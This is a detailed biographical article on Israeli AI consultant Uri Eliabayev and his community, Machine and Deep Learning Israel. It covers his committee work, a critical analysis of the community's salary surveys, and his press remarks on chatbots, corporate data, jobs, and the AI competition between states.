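# Uri Eliabayev: AI consultant and founder of Machine and Deep Learning Israel

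## How did Uri Eliabayev come to work in AI, and what does the work consist of?

Uri Eliabayev is an Israeli consultant and lecturer on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2016 he founded Machine and Deep Learning Israel (MDLI), a professional community that began as a Facebook group and now has tens of thousands of members. He has no academic degree, and makes his living by advising organisations on how to use AI and explaining the technology to people who do not build it.

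The terms machine learning, deep learning and generative AI come up constantly in his work. Machine learning means building software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (Antebi, 2021), a book-length study from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, describes how an algorithm trains on existing information, forms a statistical model of it, and then performs the same task on new data. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, the method behind today's language and image models. Generative AI covers models, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, audio or video.

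### From a gadget blog to AI

Most public information about Eliabayev's early career comes from a short profile on CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. *Uri Eliabayev* (Vidal, 2021), published on 6 January, included him in a list of people who serve as gateways to the Israeli technology sector and called him an "outlier" on it. He had written for Gadgety, an Israeli gadget blog, and completed only part of a computer science degree at Ben-Gurion University. He lacked the usual record of founding companies, but by then he was running a community of about 21,000 people.

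Vidal doesn't date the blogging or the studies, so even their order is uncertain. Eliabayev may also have worked as a product manager between reviewing gadgets and advising companies. An undated speaker page from Digital University, a Polish training organisation, lists "Product Manager" among his titles, next to AI consultant and community manager. A product manager decides what a product should do and works with the engineers who build it, so the job would be a natural step between the two. But the page gives no employer or years, and the title could equally describe work he was doing when the page was written.

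Eliabayev's own remarks suggest that he moved into AI around 2016, the year he started the community. In an interview with another Israeli blog, Brainstorm IL, which Vidal quotes, he recalled that nobody had heard of him five years earlier. He also said he was constantly reminded that "I didn't come from this field", but that its members had adopted him anyway. The account is his own, and both the interviewer and Vidal are friendly to him. Still, people don't usually invent an unfinished degree to impress an industry where many hold doctorates, so there is little reason to doubt the outline.

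The outline does not cover how he learned the subject, or whether he had consulting clients before he founded the community or gained his first ones through it.

### The consulting practice

Vidal describes the consulting as helping companies use AI tools and ideas to meet their business goals and stay competitive, with an emphasis on practical applications. According to Digital University's biography, Eliabayev works with companies that want to add AI to a product or service, and helps large organisations choose an AI solution and put it into use.

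So the work starts with an existing business that has a problem or ambition, and the consultant's job is to know what is on the market and what fits. Press and conference billings tend to call him an "AI expert", a label that covers both consultants and people who develop new algorithms, but none of these accounts credits him with any research.

Demand for this kind of advice was growing. Antebi wrote in 2020 that deep learning had made computerised learning more accurate and opened AI to broader commercial use. Retailers and banks could now buy capabilities that had existed mainly in laboratories a few years earlier, but their managers had no particular training in judging what they were offered.

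The choice has since become harder in a different way, because so many general-purpose models compete for the same customers. In a January 2025 CTech interview, *Corporate data is like gold for AI models that have already consumed*, Eliabayev said that the right model depends on how a person works and what they expect from the results.

SwissCognitive's *Uri Eliabayev*, a later biography from a Swiss-based AI network, shows how his practice has moved with the market. It lists his main areas as AI for decision makers, generative AI, community building and AI strategy, while the older Digital University page does not mention generative AI. Neither page is dated, but the membership figures indicate which came first. Digital University gives the community more than 17,000 members, which is below Vidal's figure for January 2021, and SwissCognitive gives it more than 30,000.

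The two biographies describe the consulting in almost the same words, including the phrase about choosing and implementing the best AI solution. Both are very probably based on a text that Eliabayev supplied, as speakers normally do, so they count as one source. Neither the biographies nor Vidal gives the name of a client or project, or the size of the practice. These sources also don't show how long a typical engagement lasts or whether the advice worked.

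### The lectures

The lecturing is better documented, at least as to content. Digital University prints abstracts for two talks.

One talk is for managers without a technical background. It is aimed at investors, product managers, and people in business development, marketing and sales. The abstract opens with a complaint they might make ("AI is everywhere. We get it.") and then describes the difficulty behind it, that many of them cannot see how advances in machine learning apply to their own company. The talk covers basic vocabulary, then the newest technologies, then cases of global brands that made AI part of their strategy. It is similar to his consulting, and listeners who find it persuasive could plausibly become clients.

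The other talk covers the Israeli AI sector, including startups, international companies with development centres in the country, the leading universities and their strengths, how the Israeli military and the Ministry of Defense use AI, and the local community and its initiatives. It also covers natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

In Vidal's profile, Eliabayev similarly divides the Israeli scene into the community, the universities, the military and defence sector, and an industry made up of startups and the local research teams of large companies. He adds a fifth element, the exchange between them, which he considers the most important. He acknowledges that this exchange causes friction, since corporations draw academic researchers away with enormous salaries. He also thinks that the civilian market is far ahead of the defence sector in AI, in open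 code and data as much as in hardware, and that exchange between the two benefits both. Because he runs a meeting place for all these groups, he has an obvious interest in saying that their exchange matters most, but he is also unusually well placed to see its importance.

The abstract for the mapping talk counts Israel among the great powers of AI, behind only the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the State Comptroller of Israel, the government's auditor, gives Israel's place in the Tortoise index, an international ranking based on investment, innovation and application. Israel ranked fifth of 62 countries in 2019 and ninth of 83 in 2024. It was in roughly fifth place when Eliabayev was offering the talk, so on this measure he could defensibly call it a great power but not rank it third.

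Rankings of this kind are crude. INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* (November 2025) notes that the Tortoise index doesn't adjust for population or the size of the economy, which puts a country as small as Israel at a disadvantage. The auditor's breakdown for 2024 fits the talk's emphasis fairly well. Israel excelled in human capital, research and development, which the abstract promotes, but ranked 32nd for government strategy and 65th for operating environment, which the abstract doesn't mention.

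SwissCognitive says he has lectured around the world but names no events. CTech's coverage identifies only two appearances, both in Israel. Its January 2025 interview with him took place on 31 December 2024 at Calcalist's 2025 Forecasts Conference in Tel Aviv. Its index of stories about him, titled *Uri Eliabayev*, includes a report dated 8 September 2025 on his remarks to the Calcalist AI Conference. The same newspaper group organised both conferences and published both stories.

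### The committees

Digital University also credits Eliabayev with serving on an INSS committee on AI and national security, and on the "national committees" under Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania that were responsible for establishing Israel's AI strategy. The evidence for one of these claims is much stronger than for the other.

Eliabayev certainly served on the expert committee that met for the INSS study. In a preface dated October 2020, Antebi thanks the committee's members and lists Eliabayev first, as an AI consultant and the founder of MDLI. Most of the others held posts in the armed forces, the government or INSS itself. They included the chief data officer of the military's telecommunications branch and the head of a data science group in the Prime Minister's Office. Going by the job titles, only Eliabayev and Dror Ben-David, head of AI at the company Matrix, came from private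 business.

Antebi writes that the committee's discussions helped shape the plan of the study, the list of challenges and the policy recommendations. The recommendations include a national AI strategy with a body to manage it, a continuing budget, and an ethical code for the use of AI in the security establishment. Antebi takes sole responsibility for the text, so no single proposal can be traced to Eliabayev. Although officials sat on the committee, it was not a state body, since INSS is a think tank.

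The national claim concerns the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems. In May 2018, on the Prime Minister's instructions, Israel's National Security Council appointed Ben-Israel and Matania to lead the project, which aimed to place Israel among the top five countries in core technologies, including AI. Its final report came out in September 2020. According to the State Comptroller of Israel, the project drew on 14 professional teams and hundreds of experts, who volunteered for about two years.

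*The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* (2020), Tel Aviv University's web page presenting the report, lists only Ben-Israel, Matania and a coordinator, Lihie Friedman. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes that Eliabayev volunteered on one of the 14 teams. For now the claim rests on the biographies, which don't specify which team he joined or what he did there.

The claim is still believable. A project looking for hundreds of volunteers with knowledge of AI would have had good reason to call on the person who ran the country's largest online group of such people. The Digital University page probably dates from while the initiative was still at work, and it names the two professors, who could have objected. Its other committee claim is also true. The later SwissCognitive biography uses the past tense and leaves out the professors' names and the INSS committee. It says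 only that Eliabayev "was part of the national committees", which sounds grander than the original and is harder to check.

Those committees were assigned to establish Israel's strategy, but their plan did not become policy. The final report proposed projects with a budget of 10 billion shekels. The State Comptroller of Israel found that nobody presented the recommendations to the government, no authorised government forum discussed them, and they received no budget. The auditor blamed administrative delays unrelated to the quality of the experts' work.

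The programme Israel adopted came from a different committee, led by Orna Berry, which reported in December 2020. INSS traces the government's 2021 decision to that committee's recommendations. The budget was about one billion shekels through 2027, a tenth of what the National Initiative had asked for. In the auditor's view, even this did not amount to a strategy, and as of the 2024 report Israel still had no long-term national plan for AI.

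Some of the initiative's ideas returned in 2025, when a third government committee, under Yaakov Nagel, again set the goal of a place among the top five countries and again asked for a national supercomputer, this time at a cost of 18 billion shekels. INSS notes that Ben-Israel and Matania had already proposed such a machine, which would rank around twentieth in the world and cost about one billion shekels over five years.

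## What is Machine and Deep Learning Israel, and what has it produced?

Eliabayev joined the INSS committee as the founder of MDLI, which was then about four years old and consisted mainly of a Facebook group. According to *Average monthly pay in AI in Israel soars to NIS 36,500*, published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes on 28 April 2021, he started MDLI to create a high-quality professional setting where people working in the field in Israel could share information, present new subjects, consult one another and find collaborators. In Vidal's account, his aim was more personal: he wanted a cohesive community whose members would help each other and build their networks.

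The group began in 2016, probably in the second half of the year. Eliabayev told Brainstorm IL that he published his first salary survey when the community was a year and a half old, and Globes puts that survey three years before the spring of 2021.

### What the community runs

The community has expanded beyond its Facebook group to include a job board and a website of news and technical articles, with an emphasis on Israeli work. In the online interview series *AI Talks*, Fadida also mentions a question-and-answer group, a jobs poll and a list of academic researchers. The entry in Startupim's directory of the Israeli technology sector, *Machine & Deep Learning Israel · raw details*, also lists a LinkedIn page and a YouTube channel.

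There is less detail about MDLI's events. Vidal mentions online and in-person meetups but gives no dates, speakers or attendance. Fadida hosted an online meetup where Eliabayev talked about how the MDLI community had evolved, but it was part of Fadida's own series, not an MDLI event. According to the announcement, Eliabayev had started the group three years earlier, so the meetup took place around 2019 or 2020.

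MDLI seems to be a very small operation for its audience. Startupim's *Machine & Deep Learning Israel Overview* lists a team of one and tags the community as a nonprofit, though a directory tag doesn't establish its legal status. Qwak, a company that sells a platform for building and running machine learning models, announces a partnership with MDLI and a special offer for its members on an undated page titled *We focus on operations so you can focus on the science*. Qwak doesn't publish the terms. A nonprofit can have commercial partners, but it remains unclear who pays for MDLI's website and job board.

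### How many people belong to it

*In Israel, AI Pays Off, New Survey Shows* (Baumer, 2019) put the group at 15,500 members in September 2019. Vidal reported about 21,000 for January 2021, and Globes reported about 22,000 that April. Digital University gives an undated figure of 17,000, which probably dates from early 2020.

The highest count, more than 30,000, comes from SwissCognitive's biography, which is also undated. The group gained roughly 340 members a month between September 2019 and April 2021, and at that pace it would have passed 30,000 in the spring of 2023. A date around then would fit the biography's mention of generative AI, which consultants had reason to advertise after ChatGPT appeared. This is an extrapolation, and there is no dated count to check it against. Startupim's record, last updated on 17 May 2026, lists the community as active but still gives it 14,000 members,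 which was already too low when the directory created the entry in January 2020.

Most of these numbers presumably come from Eliabayev, but he had little room to exaggerate because Facebook displays the size of a group. The bigger problem is that joining takes a click, and people who change careers or lose interest rarely leave. Globes describes the members as experts and beginners from universities, industry and the military. SwissCognitive's biography calls all 30,000 of them "the leading AI talents in Israel", which can't be right if beginners are welcome. The count measures how many people Eliabayev can reach, not how many of them work in AI or read what he posts.

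Membership figures support the claim that MDLI is the largest AI community in the country. *Largest Machine Intelligence groups*, a listing on the event-organising site Meetup, shows eight groups with a combined 25,921 members. The largest groups it names are all in Tel Aviv, led by DataHack with 8,513. GenAI Israel, a younger community with over 7,000 practitioners, describes itself as the country's largest for generative AI, a narrower claim that doesn't conflict with MDLI's. Globes also calls MDLI the "most active" community, but there are no figures on activity. GenAI Israel's members talk mostly in WhatsApp groups, so a smaller membership there could easily produce more conversation.

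### The community's place in the Israeli sector

Eliabayev credits the strength of Israeli AI to five components, the first of which is the community. Another is the universities, and he claims that an Israeli speaker presents a "best paper" at almost every important conference. Vidal reports this without examples, and it sounds more like enthusiasm than the result of a count.

MDLI's surveys partly support his idea that academia, industry and the military come together in one community. Respondents in 2019 included conscripts, government employees and people from startups and corporations. But industry dominated the responses, and Globes reports that academic researchers made up only 1% of the sample in 2021. Professors may belong to the group without answering its salary surveys.

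Eliabayev acknowledges that the pull of corporate salaries on university researchers causes friction, and the surveys also include data on this pay gap. In 2021, private-sector researchers with at least six years' experience and no management duties earned an average of 53,000 shekels a month, the top of the range Globes reported. Academic researchers were among the lowest paid people in the sample.

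### The salary surveys

The surveys are the most substantial thing MDLI has produced that outsiders can examine. Eliabayev compiled the 2019 report with the data scientist Omri Goldstein, who also analysed the results in 2021. According to Startupim's summaries of the Hebrew reports, respondents described their daily difficulties and the tools they used as well as their pay, and in the earliest survey the most common way of finding a job was through friends or family.

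The 2021 results appeared in Globes and, on the same day, in CTech's *Data scientists' salaries reach crazy highs as the war for tech talent* (2021). The main results of the three surveys, in shekels a month, were:

| Survey | Respondents | Average pay | Men's lead over women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not given | Just over 29,000 | 2,500 | Startupim |
| 2019 | 569, of whom 402 fully employed | 31,000 | 2,600 | Baumer |
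| 2021 | 1,250 or 997 | 36,500 | About 3,000 | CTech, Globes |

CTech calls the survey annual but compares it with one from two years earlier, so MDLI evidently skipped 2020. It is unclear whether the survey continued after 2021. CTech's *MDLI* tag page lists only the April 2021 story, though the Hebrew press may well have covered later editions.

These salaries are high by Israeli standards. When the 2019 survey closed in March, the average private-sector wage was 10,634 shekels, about a third of what MDLI's respondents earned. Half of them earned between 22,500 and 37,500. Researchers had the highest average, at 36,000, just ahead of chief technology officers and machine learning engineers, while analysts had the lowest, at 19,000. Pay rose with education, from 27,000 for a bachelor's degree to 31,000 for a master's and 38,000 for a doctorate.

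The survey's main finding in 2021 was that people working for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook or Apple in Israel earned far more than those at other companies, 55,700 on average against 39,000. Eliabayev told CTech that he had known the giants paid more but "had no idea how much more". He attributed the general rise in pay to demand for data scientists, the maturity of companies that can afford a data team, and the giants' continued hiring through the pandemic. He also told Globes that the barriers to entry were very high. Most respondents had a second degree or more, so new workers arrived slowly and employers competed for the existing ones. Eliabayev himself entered the field without a first degree, but as an organiser and adviser, while the survey covers people who build the systems.

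### How far to trust the numbers

About 4% of the members answered in 2019. The 402 employees in the sample would have been enough for most purposes if Goldstein had drawn them at random from the whole profession. Given the spread of salaries he found, their average would then have been within roughly 1,100 shekels of the true one. But the sample was self-selected, meaning that the respondents chose to take part and may differ from the group they are taken to represent. People who suspect they are underpaid have a reason to fill in a salary survey, and so do people who are proud of their pay. The results don't show which motive was more common, so the average could be too high or too low.

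The sample is small enough that averages for its subgroups can be unreliable. Baumer reports that men with doctorates earned an average of 41,000 shekels in 2019, while women with doctorates earned 27,000, no more than the average for a bachelor's degree. Doctorate holders as a whole averaged 38,000, so women must have made up about a fifth of them. Since 12% of respondents had a doctorate, that means only about ten to fifteen women, and a few unusual salaries could shift their average by thousands of shekels. The pay gap between men and women with doctorates narrowed from 34% in 2019 to 24% in 2021, but it would be rash to call that progress when the figures rest on so few people.

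Eliabayev and Goldstein cautioned in 2019 that they still had nowhere near enough data for an accurate statistical model, and that their model could not identify causes. For example, half of the women with doctorates had earned them in computer science or engineering, compared with 82% of the men, so some of the difference in pay probably reflects the field of study. The higher average salary for people with doctorates also doesn't prove that earning one would raise a given person's salary.

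The averages are also hard to compare from year to year because different people answered each time. The average rose from 31,000 to 36,500, or almost 18% (CTech says around 15%). Part of the rise must be real, given how hard companies were competing. But if a larger share of the 2021 respondents worked for the giants, the average would have gone up even if nobody had received a raise. Eliabayev partly concedes this when he says that the big companies' hiring "also affected the average".

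The 2021 figures for the giants are too low. The highest answer on the form was "70,000 or more", and everyone who chose it was counted as earning exactly 70,000. This practice, called top-coding, hides how much the highest earners make. Unexpectedly many people chose that option, most of them at the five giants. Community members had told Eliabayev that researchers with doctorates could make 100,000 or more. If one in five of the giants' employees in the sample earned 100,000, the group's true average would be 6,000 higher than reported.

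Globes also gives the median salary for the giants, 60,000 shekels. The median is the better figure to use because raising a salary from 70,000 to 100,000 changes the average but not the median. In most pay data, a few very high earners pull the average above the median. Here the average is lower, as one would expect if the form had cut off the highest salaries.

### Two discrepancies in the 2021 results

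The 2021 averages seem inconsistent. Employees of the giants earned an average of 55,700 and employees of other companies 39,000, yet the average for all respondents was 36,500. The combined average of two groups has to lie between their separate averages, so the overall figure must include people who belong to neither group.

The most likely explanation for the gap is people who don't work for companies. The 2019 survey had reached conscripts and government employees, and there is no reason to think that the 2021 survey excluded them. If they earned 20,000 on average, they would have to make up at least 13% of the sample to close the gap, and more once the giants' high salaries are included. Academic researchers, at 1%, are far too few to explain it alone. Part-time workers could account for some of the rest. The company averages may also cover only certain jobs, since CTech describes the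 39,000 as pay "in the same professions". Leaving out analysts would have raised the company figure only a little, since they were just 4% of the sample.

A simple misprint in the overall average is less likely. Globes first printed 38,500, the average for Tel Aviv, and then corrected it to 36,500. But even 38,500 would have been below both company figures, and Tel Aviv had the highest average of any region. The corrected number is also consistent with the results by sex. CTech reports an average of 34,300 for women, about 3,000 less than for men, which gives an overall average of 36,500 if women made up 27% of the sample. In 2019 they made up about 26%.

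The other discrepancy is in the number of respondents. CTech reports 1,250 and Globes reports 997. Both published the same averages on 28 April 2021, so they were surely describing the same survey. Perhaps 1,250 people responded and 997 of them had jobs in the field or gave a usable salary. The 2019 survey had a similar gap, with 402 of its 569 respondents fully employed. Baumer attributes that year's average of 31,000 to all respondents, while Startupim's summaries attribute it to full-time employees, which makes more sense for a figure about monthly pay. However, Eliabayev told CTech that users of MDLI's salary calculator could "consult" 1,200 people, which suggests that most of the 1,250 respondents in 2021 did report their pay. He may just have been rounding, and neither outlet explains its number.

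Jerusalem had the lowest average pay of any region in 2021, at 26,100 shekels, more than 10,000 below the national average. The organisers suggested that this was because the city had more analysts (12% of respondents there, against 4% overall) and more academic researchers (6% against 1%), who earn the least. This can explain only part of the gap. Even if those people earned 20,000 shekels less than everyone else, the extra 13 percentage points would lower the city's average by about 2,600. The organisers also suggested that the big corporations have their development centres elsewhere, which probably matters more.

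### The gender gap and the uses of the surveys

Men's lead over women was about 8% in all three surveys. This consistency is mildly reassuring, but a survey that attracts the same kinds of people each time will also repeat the same bias.

Official figures for high tech show a much wider gap. *Men Employed in High-Tech Earn 44% More Than Women in the Sector*, from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that supports the technology industry, puts average monthly pay in 2023 at 33,212 shekels for men and 23,014 for women. Women therefore earned 31% less than men, compared with 8% less among MDLI's respondents. The official figures cover everyone employed in high tech, while MDLI's cover a narrow set of data jobs, so much of the wider gap may come from which jobs women hold. Women were also overrepresented in the lowest paid role in MDLI's 2019 data, making up 45% of analysts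 but only about a quarter of all respondents. Differences in role don't explain the whole gap, because male data scientists still earned about 3,000 shekels more than female ones.

Eliabayev hoped that publishing pay would help narrow such differences. Several women told him they had used the first report to ask their employers for a raise. By April 2021 he spoke of "many messages" about previous years' reports. Only he has described these messages, and he doesn't say how many of the women got the raise. His account is plausible, though, since salary data from hundreds of people in the same field makes a better argument than a guess.

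In 2021 MDLI also opened a salary calculator to the public, which breaks down average pay by profession, experience and company size. Eliabayev argued for it by saying that people usually compare pay with three to five close friends. Those friends are likely to have similar jobs and similar pay, so they are a flawed sample too, like the thousand self-selected strangers behind the calculator. Some employers disliked the publicity. Recruiters told him that the figures for the five giants could make it harder for them to hire, because candidates would now know what pay they were giving up by working elsewhere.

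## How did the press come to quote Eliabayev, and on what subjects?

Eliabayev first appeared in the newspapers because of the salary surveys. Reporters covering the competition for AI workers wanted figures, which MDLI had. By 2025 a business newspaper was inviting him to speak about China, the Gulf states and Iran.

### From salaries to geopolitics

The earliest news item on record is an article of 3 September 2019 in TheMarker, a Hebrew business daily, which is listed in Startupim's *Machine & Deep Learning Israel*. Its headline is about data scientists' average pay and how many of them are women. Two days later, Baumer covered the survey behind the article for CTech, naming Eliabayev as the survey's co-author but not quoting him. At about that time, Fadida interviewed him about the community for *AI Talks*, and the interview is still the only episode in the podcast's listing.

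Vidal's January 2021 profile of Eliabayev took its quotations from the blog Brainstorm IL. The first news reports with new quotations appeared that April and went a little beyond the survey. In CTech's *Data scientists' salaries reach crazy highs* (2021), Eliabayev said that the layoffs and pay cuts of the early pandemic had soon reversed. Judging by demand on MDLI's job board, he thought companies were preparing to hire more data scientists and machine learning engineers "than ever before". He told Globes that he expected pay to keep rising for years, a forecast that is hard to check without a later survey. CTech republished its story as one of its top ten of 2021.

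CTech's next story about him came nearly four years later, in January 2025, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Vidal, again the reporter, called him "an AI expert" and wrote about AI as a whole. In September 2025 another CTech reporter, Maayan Manela, introduced him as an adviser to "organizations, companies, and governments". Neither story mentions MDLI, the community that had got him into the papers. The mention of governments was also new, since his speaker biographies list companies and large organisations as clients and the national committees separately. Manela doesn't name any government that he has advised.

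| Date | Outlet | Subject | Eliabayev's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2019 | TheMarker | Salary survey | Unknown |
| 5 September 2019 | CTech | Salary survey | Named as co-author |
| 2019 or 2020 | *AI Talks* | MDLI | Interviewed |
| Before January 2021 | Brainstorm IL | His career and MDLI | Interviewed |
| 6 January 2021 | CTech | Profile | Quoted from Brainstorm IL |
| 28 April 2021 | CTech | Salary survey | Quoted |
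| 28 April 2021 | Globes | Salary survey | Quoted |
| 2 January 2025 | CTech | AI models, data and jobs | Interviewed at a Calcalist conference |
| 8 September 2025 | CTech | AI competition between states | Spoke at a Calcalist conference |

Excluding the blog and the podcast, the coverage consists of seven news items in six years, five of them from the Calcalist group. Both items published since ChatGPT's release came from conferences that Calcalist organised. A newspaper has its own reasons to write about speakers at its events, so this is weaker evidence of his standing than a call from a rival paper's reporter would be. TheMarker and Globes are independent of Calcalist, but they were writing about his survey.

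This coverage shows that one newspaper group has featured him repeatedly. He may also be a regular voice in Hebrew media, but the table isn't enough to establish that, because almost everything in it appeared in English, and English editions carry only part of what their Hebrew parents publish. CTech's index of stories about him is also incomplete, since it omits the survey reports. Hebrew television and radio could add many more appearances.

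### The interview of January 2025

CTech's *Corporate data is like gold for AI models* condenses a podcast interview with Eliabayev from a business conference held in collaboration with Bank Hapoalim and the Phoenix Group. He talked mostly about using AI products, not building them.

He began with the differences between chatbots. "Each model develops its own personality," he said, apparently meaning its style of answering. He liked ChatGPT for its well-organised paragraphs, which he compared to short summary articles. Anthropic's Claude often answered in bullet points, which he liked less. He preferred Google's Gemini for analysing audio and video. The reporter also paraphrased him as saying that some users had grown fond of Grok, from Elon Musk's company, because it was blunt, less politically correct and often ignored copyright. These were one user's impressions at the end of 2024, and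 they are dated now that the companies have replaced all those models.

His method for choosing has lasted better. "I strongly believe in trial and error," he said, which is sensible advice for a person picking a chatbot, because trying several is easy and the choice is partly a matter of taste. A large organisation has a harder problem. The same model can answer a question well one day and badly the next, so a few tries may only show which model got lucky. The organisation would do better to give every candidate the same set of its own tasks, run each task several times, and have someone score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Eliabayev may do this for clients, but the interview doesn't cover it.

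He did explain that the differences arise because developers can make models respond in particular ways by "exposing them to new data or integrating guidance mechanisms". New training data changes the model itself. CTech doesn't explain what he meant by guidance mechanisms, but standing instructions and filters would fit, which steer a model's answers without retraining it. The reporter's example is a model designed to observe copyright law or avoid controversial topics.

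The headline came from his remarks on data. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, mostly from the internet, and Eliabayev thought this source was nearly used up: "What could be collected has already been collected." He considered the volume of new material small compared with what the models had already been trained on. He saw the remedy in companies' records of their processes, customers and products, which he said are "like gold for these models".

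The interview conflates two ideas. One is that AI developers have run short of text for training general models and could use corporate records to make up the shortage. The other is that a company gets more out of AI when the system can draw on the company's own records. Eliabayev's reasons support only the second, because he spoke of systems adapting to "an organization's specific needs". That is a good argument for a firm to organize its files, but it does little to relieve the developers' shortage, since most firms won't give confidential records to a supplier that also serves their competitors. A firm can also let a model look up documents as it answers, without adding them to anyone's training data. Developers can also address the shortage in other ways, such as training on text that models generate.

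Eliabayev was mostly reassuring about employment. He said AI would take over routine tasks and free employees for "more creative and complex work", and CTech paraphrased him as saying that it would transform work rather than eliminate jobs entirely. But he also warned that "the demands on employees will increase", because they would have to learn to work with AI systems and understand their limits. The prediction is common among people who advise companies on adopting AI, and it serves their interests. It also depends on a distinction between routine work for AI and creative work for people, yet earlier in the published article he said that he used ChatGPT to write creative texts. If AI can do some of the creative work too, employees won't necessarily spend the time it saves on more creative work. Whether an employer then keeps the same number of staff depends on how much more work it can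 sell, which he didn't discuss.

At the end of the interview, he said China was "closing the gap at an impressive pace". He contrasted the West, where private companies lead, with China, where the government works closely with firms. Within weeks, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Western investors with a model that rivalled leading American ones and was cheap to run.

His example was less convincing. He described a Chinese model that received a task in English, "thought" in Chinese and replied in English, and took this as a sign of how well such models understand context. Some models do write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with hard problems. But the switch to Chinese may only reflect the amount of Chinese in the training data, and it makes the steps harder to check for users who don't read Chinese.

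### The talk of September 2025

Eight months later, his subject was competition between states. CTech's *The AI race is wide open* mixes quotation with unattributed summary, and the difference matters because the weakest claims are in the summary. The reporter wrote the phrase "strategic asset", which gives the story its theme. Eliabayev's closest quoted statement is that AI "became a strategic part of many national doctrines".

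He dated this change to the release of ChatGPT, when, he said, many countries realised that AI could alter the balance of power. He said Western companies moved first, citing Claude, the image generator Midjourney and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and that the West had also taken the lead in open source, meaning models anyone may download and adapt. Some countries felt they were falling behind, and he called the result a "new geopolitical arms race".

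Several governments had AI in their national plans years before ChatGPT, so this account starts the history too late. The United Arab Emirates, one of the talk's main examples, appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and founded its AI university in 2019. Israel's National Initiative began in 2018. ChatGPT made governments move faster and brought in some that had paid no attention to AI.

He now went further on China than he had in January, saying that Chinese developers had "caught up" in text, images and video. He called DeepSeek's release a turning point because the company matched Western results with less money and published its model openly. He described DeepSeek as a hedge fund with a large stock of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. DeepSeek is actually an AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, but he was right about where its chips came from.

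The passage on the Gulf states is neither quoted from Eliabayev nor attributed to him, so it could be a summary of his slides or the reporter's own addition. It contains the least reliable figure in the story, a $5 billion investment by Microsoft in the Emirati technology company G42, described as "its largest ever". Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The higher number may include other spending in the Emirates, but CTech gives no source for it. If "its" refers to Microsoft, the description is also wrong, because the company had put far more into OpenAI. CTech also says in this passage that Saudi Arabia has a $40 billion fund, one of the region's most powerful computers, and first place in the world for government AI strategy, but it doesn't name the ranking.

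The claims about Iran are in Eliabayev's own words. He said that Iran was developing weapons with AI and smuggling computer parts to build supercomputers, and that in its latest fighting with Iran, Israel had begun to target AI scientists instead of nuclear ones. If he meant the war of June 2025, as he almost certainly did, he was wrong about the nuclear scientists. Israel killed a number of them in that war and announced it at the time. It may have targeted AI specialists as well, and some of the dead could have been both, but this serious claim rests on one sentence he said at a conference. He named nobody, and CTech offers no corroboration. Apart from the remark about Iranian weapons, he doesn't discuss AI safety, regulation or catastrophic risk in any of this coverage, so his views on them are unknown.

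His claim about Israel's position is much better supported. He said that the country had been fifth in international rankings until a few years ago and was now ninth, which he called "very unfortunate". Those figures match Israel's places in the Tortoise index for 2021 and 2024, though he spoke of rankings in the plural.

He blamed the decline mainly on investment in Israel that "is not keeping pace with global levels". He didn't say whether he meant public or private money. Public spending would fit his complaint, since the state programme has a modest budget. But the auditor singled out government strategy and operating environment as the weak spots in the 2024 ranking, and more money alone would not fix either. Some of the fall may also have had little to do with Israel. The later edition covered more countries, and a small country can maintain its own effort and still slip when larger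 ones start spending heavily.

Eliabayev concluded hopefully that the race was still "wide open" and that Israel had the researchers and companies to be at the front of it. CTech reports no specific proposal from him for how to get there. Two months after the talk, INSS was analysing the Nagel committee's plan, which would largely answer his complaint if the government funded it. The government never funded the National Initiative's plan.
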